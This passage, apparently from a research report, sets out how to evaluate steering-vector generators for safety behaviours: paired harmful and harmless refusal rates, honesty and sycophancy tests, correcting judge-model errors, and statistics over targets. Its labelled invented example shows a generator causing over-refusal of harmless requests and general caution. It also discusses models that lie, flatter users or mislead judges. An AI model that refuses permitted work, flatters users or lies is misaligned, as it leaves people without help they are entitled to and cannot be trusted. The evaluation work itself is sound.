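For refusal, the simplest solution is to report two rates: the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests refused. Yang and colleagues likewise keep attack success rates separate from false refusal rates. The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones, for example by asking about the symptoms of a poisoning instead of how to cause one. Otherwise a model that refuses anything mentioning poison would appear selective. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), similarly distinguish preserving unrelated abilities from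 preserving behaviors close to the target, and they note that evaluations often neglect the latter.

The prompts should also vary in language. Yang and colleagues tested the smaller Gemma model with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts instead of English ones. Prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall AxBench score, while HyperSteer kept 57% and FLAS 43%. HyperSteer's replies expressed the concepts as strongly as before but became less relevant to the user's instructions. FLAS's gain in concept score fell by more than half.

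To test honesty, the laboratory can compare the model's statements with its beliefs, as in MASK, but it should elicit each belief both with and without the intervention. Suppose the unsteered model believes that a battle took place in 1815, and the user insists on 1814. If the intervention makes the model say 1814 in both the pressured and the neutral conversation, the statement matches the steered belief and would count as honest. Comparing the steered and unsteered beliefs shows that the intervention changed the belief itself, and the report should count such cases separately.

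For the other questions, the report should give the share of replies that state the belief, contradict it or avoid the question.

In a sycophancy test, the user should be right in half of the questions. Luo and colleagues wrote two versions of 64 questions, one where the user asserts a wrong answer and one where the user asserts the correct one. They steered two models against sycophancy and scored each in two ways. In all four cases, steering made the model favor the correct answer more strongly when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also made the model favor the correct answer less when the user was right, as a model would if it had learned to oppose users in general.

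The laboratory also has to read free-form replies. In the same study, the only case that passed both tests was in Qwen3-14B, measured by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. When three people rated the models' written replies, Qwen did not clearly improve, but the other model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, passed. DeepSeek's replies gave the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, with no loss for users who were right.

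### Correcting for judge errors

People cannot read every reply, so most tests rely on a judge model. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge detects the behavior when it is present, and q₀ the probability that it correctly reports its absence. If the true rate is θ, the judge reports a rate of

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

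θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a reported rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 33%. The laboratory must estimate q₁ and q₀ from human-labeled replies, which adds uncertainty. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 100 labeled replies of each kind would give a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points in this example, even with an unlimited number of test replies.

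The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's accuracy differs between steered and unsteered replies. Suppose a model lies in 40% of its replies with or without steering. The judge catches 90% of the lies in unsteered text but only 70% in steered text, where phrases like "to be frank" mislead it. It wrongly flags 10% of the honest replies in both.

| Replies | True lies | Reported lies | Corrected with unsteered accuracy | Corrected with own accuracy |
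|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40% | 42% | 40% | 40% |
| Steered | 40% | 34% | 30% | 40% |

The raw scores suggest a drop of 8 points, and the shared correction enlarges it to 10, though nothing has changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case from a comparison of two models on biology questions. For one judge, q₀ + q₁ − 1 (1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one) was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. In one subject, a shared correction reversed, with high confidence, which model appeared more accurate. People should therefore label a separate sample of replies for each intervention that matters to the verdict.

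A judge that works for visible concepts may still fail on honesty. Fan and colleagues' judge agreed well with people about features such as emojis and personas, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Luo and colleagues required an average F1 score of 0.80 from their judge on replies about disputed facts, but it reached only 0.56. The human raters almost always agreed with one another, so the task was not especially ambiguous.

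Two precautions take almost no effort. The judge should not be told which model wrote a reply or whether steering was on, a precaution Raj took. A laboratory should also use different models to judge replies and to write the generator's training replies, since Sun and colleagues suspect that their judge may have favored text written by the same model.

### Counting targets

A claim that a generator handles held-out safety targets is about targets, so each target counts as one observation, however many prompts the laboratory uses. If results vary between targets with a standard deviation of s_t and between prompts with one of s_p, the average over T targets with n prompts each has a standard error of

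√(s_t²/T + s_p²/(T·n)).

Suppose s_t is 20 percentage points, s_p is 50, and the laboratory tests ten targets with 200 prompts each. The standard error is 6.4 points. Doubling the prompts per target leaves it at 6.4, while doubling the number of targets reduces it to 4.5.

A clean record on ten targets is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the generator fails on a share p of all safety targets, and the ten are independent random draws, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

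(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten successes out of ten are therefore compatible with failure on about a quarter of safety targets. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 successes in a row. The same formula applies to the search of the training data. A search that finds all 20 hidden descriptions could still miss up to 14% of similar ones.

The calculation assumes that targets are independent, but targets from the same family aren't. "Refuse requests about weapons" and "refuse requests about drugs" probably rely on the same mechanism, so a generator that produces one will usually produce the other. Suppose ten targets come from five groups, and targets within a group always succeed or fail together. Ten successes then count as five observations, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. If all ten targets belong to one group, they count as one observation, and the bound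 is 95%.

A better design covers many kinds of safety behavior, including honesty, refusal, privacy, admitting mistakes and accepting correction. The laboratory could list 60 such behaviors before training and draw the test targets at random, since the formula does not apply to a few targets chosen for being well known. It should also train the generator with several random seeds, because a single run may do well by chance.

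### Strength and the worst target

The laboratory has to set the intervention's strength without data from the held-out targets. It could choose the strength that works best on the training targets, or the highest one that keeps the change on neutral prompts below a fixed limit. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method on the same examples they used for scoring, and they acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

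Raj shows why strengths should be frozen before the final test. He looked for fitted vectors that lowered scores by no more than 1 percentage point on each of three capability benchmarks. Of the 24 that passed on the selection data, 23 still changed the target behavior on new data, but only 9 of those also stayed within the 1-point limit.

After the strength is frozen, the report should also show results at several other strengths. Fan and colleagues found that success rises with strength and then falls as the replies become incoherent, and that the useful range differs greatly between concepts. If refusal does poorly at one strength, the vector may be wrong, or refusal may only need a higher strength than topics do. Results across the full range distinguish these cases, but a peak at another strength would not count as a zero-shot success.

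An evaluation should report the score on the worst target separately, because good results on nine milder behaviors can keep the average high even when the generator fails completely on refusal. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) similarly judges a method by its worst result under prompt perturbations rather than its average.

However, the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below that target's true success rate. If ten targets have the same true success rate and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, the lowest score will be about 5 points too low on average. The laboratory should therefore test the worst target again on new prompts and report the second result.

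### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A laboratory has removed all safety behaviors from its training data and retrained a generator that outputs one steering vector per description. It tests refusal on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, and honesty on 400 questions with pressure to lie. Before looking at any results, it sets these conditions for a pass:

- The fitted vector gains at least 10 points, and the generator gains at least half as much.
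- The generator beats the nearest training target and the best of 99 random vectors by at least 5 points.
- A paraphrase keeps at least three quarters of the gain, and the negated and unrelated descriptions produce at most a quarter of it.
- Refusals of harmless requests, and evasions in the honesty test, rise by at most 3 points.

The refusal columns show interventions for refusal, and the honesty columns show interventions for honesty. All rates are corrected for judge errors.

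| Intervention (invented data) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Belief stated | Belief contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 50% | 40% |
| Description as a prompt | 66% | 7% | 62% | 28% |
| Fitted vector | 80% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| Nearest training target | 58% | 20% | 52% | 38% |
| Best of 99 random vectors | 45% | 6% | 53% | 37% |
| Generator | 64% | 24% | 64% | 26% |
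| Generator, paraphrase | 62% | 23% | 62% | 28% |
| Generator, negation | 60% | 22% | 42% | 48% |
| Generator, unrelated description | 45% | 6% | 51% | 39% |

The refusal results look promising at first. The generator gains 24 points and the fitted vector gains 40, a transfer ratio of 0.6. The generator easily beats the random vectors, and the paraphrase keeps 92% of the gain.

But the generator fails on the refusal target. Refusals of harmless requests rise by 20 points, far above the limit of 3. The generator raises the log-odds of refusal by about 2.0 for harmless requests and only 1.0 for harmful ones, so it separates the two less well than the unsteered model does. The negated description also produces 83% of the gain. The nearest training target, "reply in a cautious, formal tone", has nearly the same effect on both kinds of request, which suggests that the generator has produced general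 caution.

The generator passes the test for honesty. It gains 14 points and the fitted vector gains 20, for a ratio of 0.7. The nearest training target, "write bluntly", gains 2 points, and the best random vector gains 3. The paraphrase keeps 86% of the generator's gain, the unrelated description produces 7% of it, and the negated description makes the model less honest. Evasions stay at 10% throughout. When users are right, the model agrees with them 95% of the time, compared with 96% without steering.

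The margin of error for the 14-point gain is about 7 points if the laboratory treats the two sets of replies as independent. The 2-point lead over the prompt could easily be due to chance, so the test gives no reason to prefer the generator to a prompt for this target. The model states its belief 57% of the time at half the chosen strength and 51% at double the strength, so the useful range is fairly narrow.

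The laboratory also tested eight other safety behaviors, and all passed. With one failure in ten independent targets, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 39%. If the ten targets form five groups of related targets, and a group fails when any of its targets fails, one group in five has failed and the upper bound on the share of failing groups is 66%. The laboratory can report that its generator transferred to honesty at one strength and failed on refusal, but not that it handles held-out safety targets reliably.
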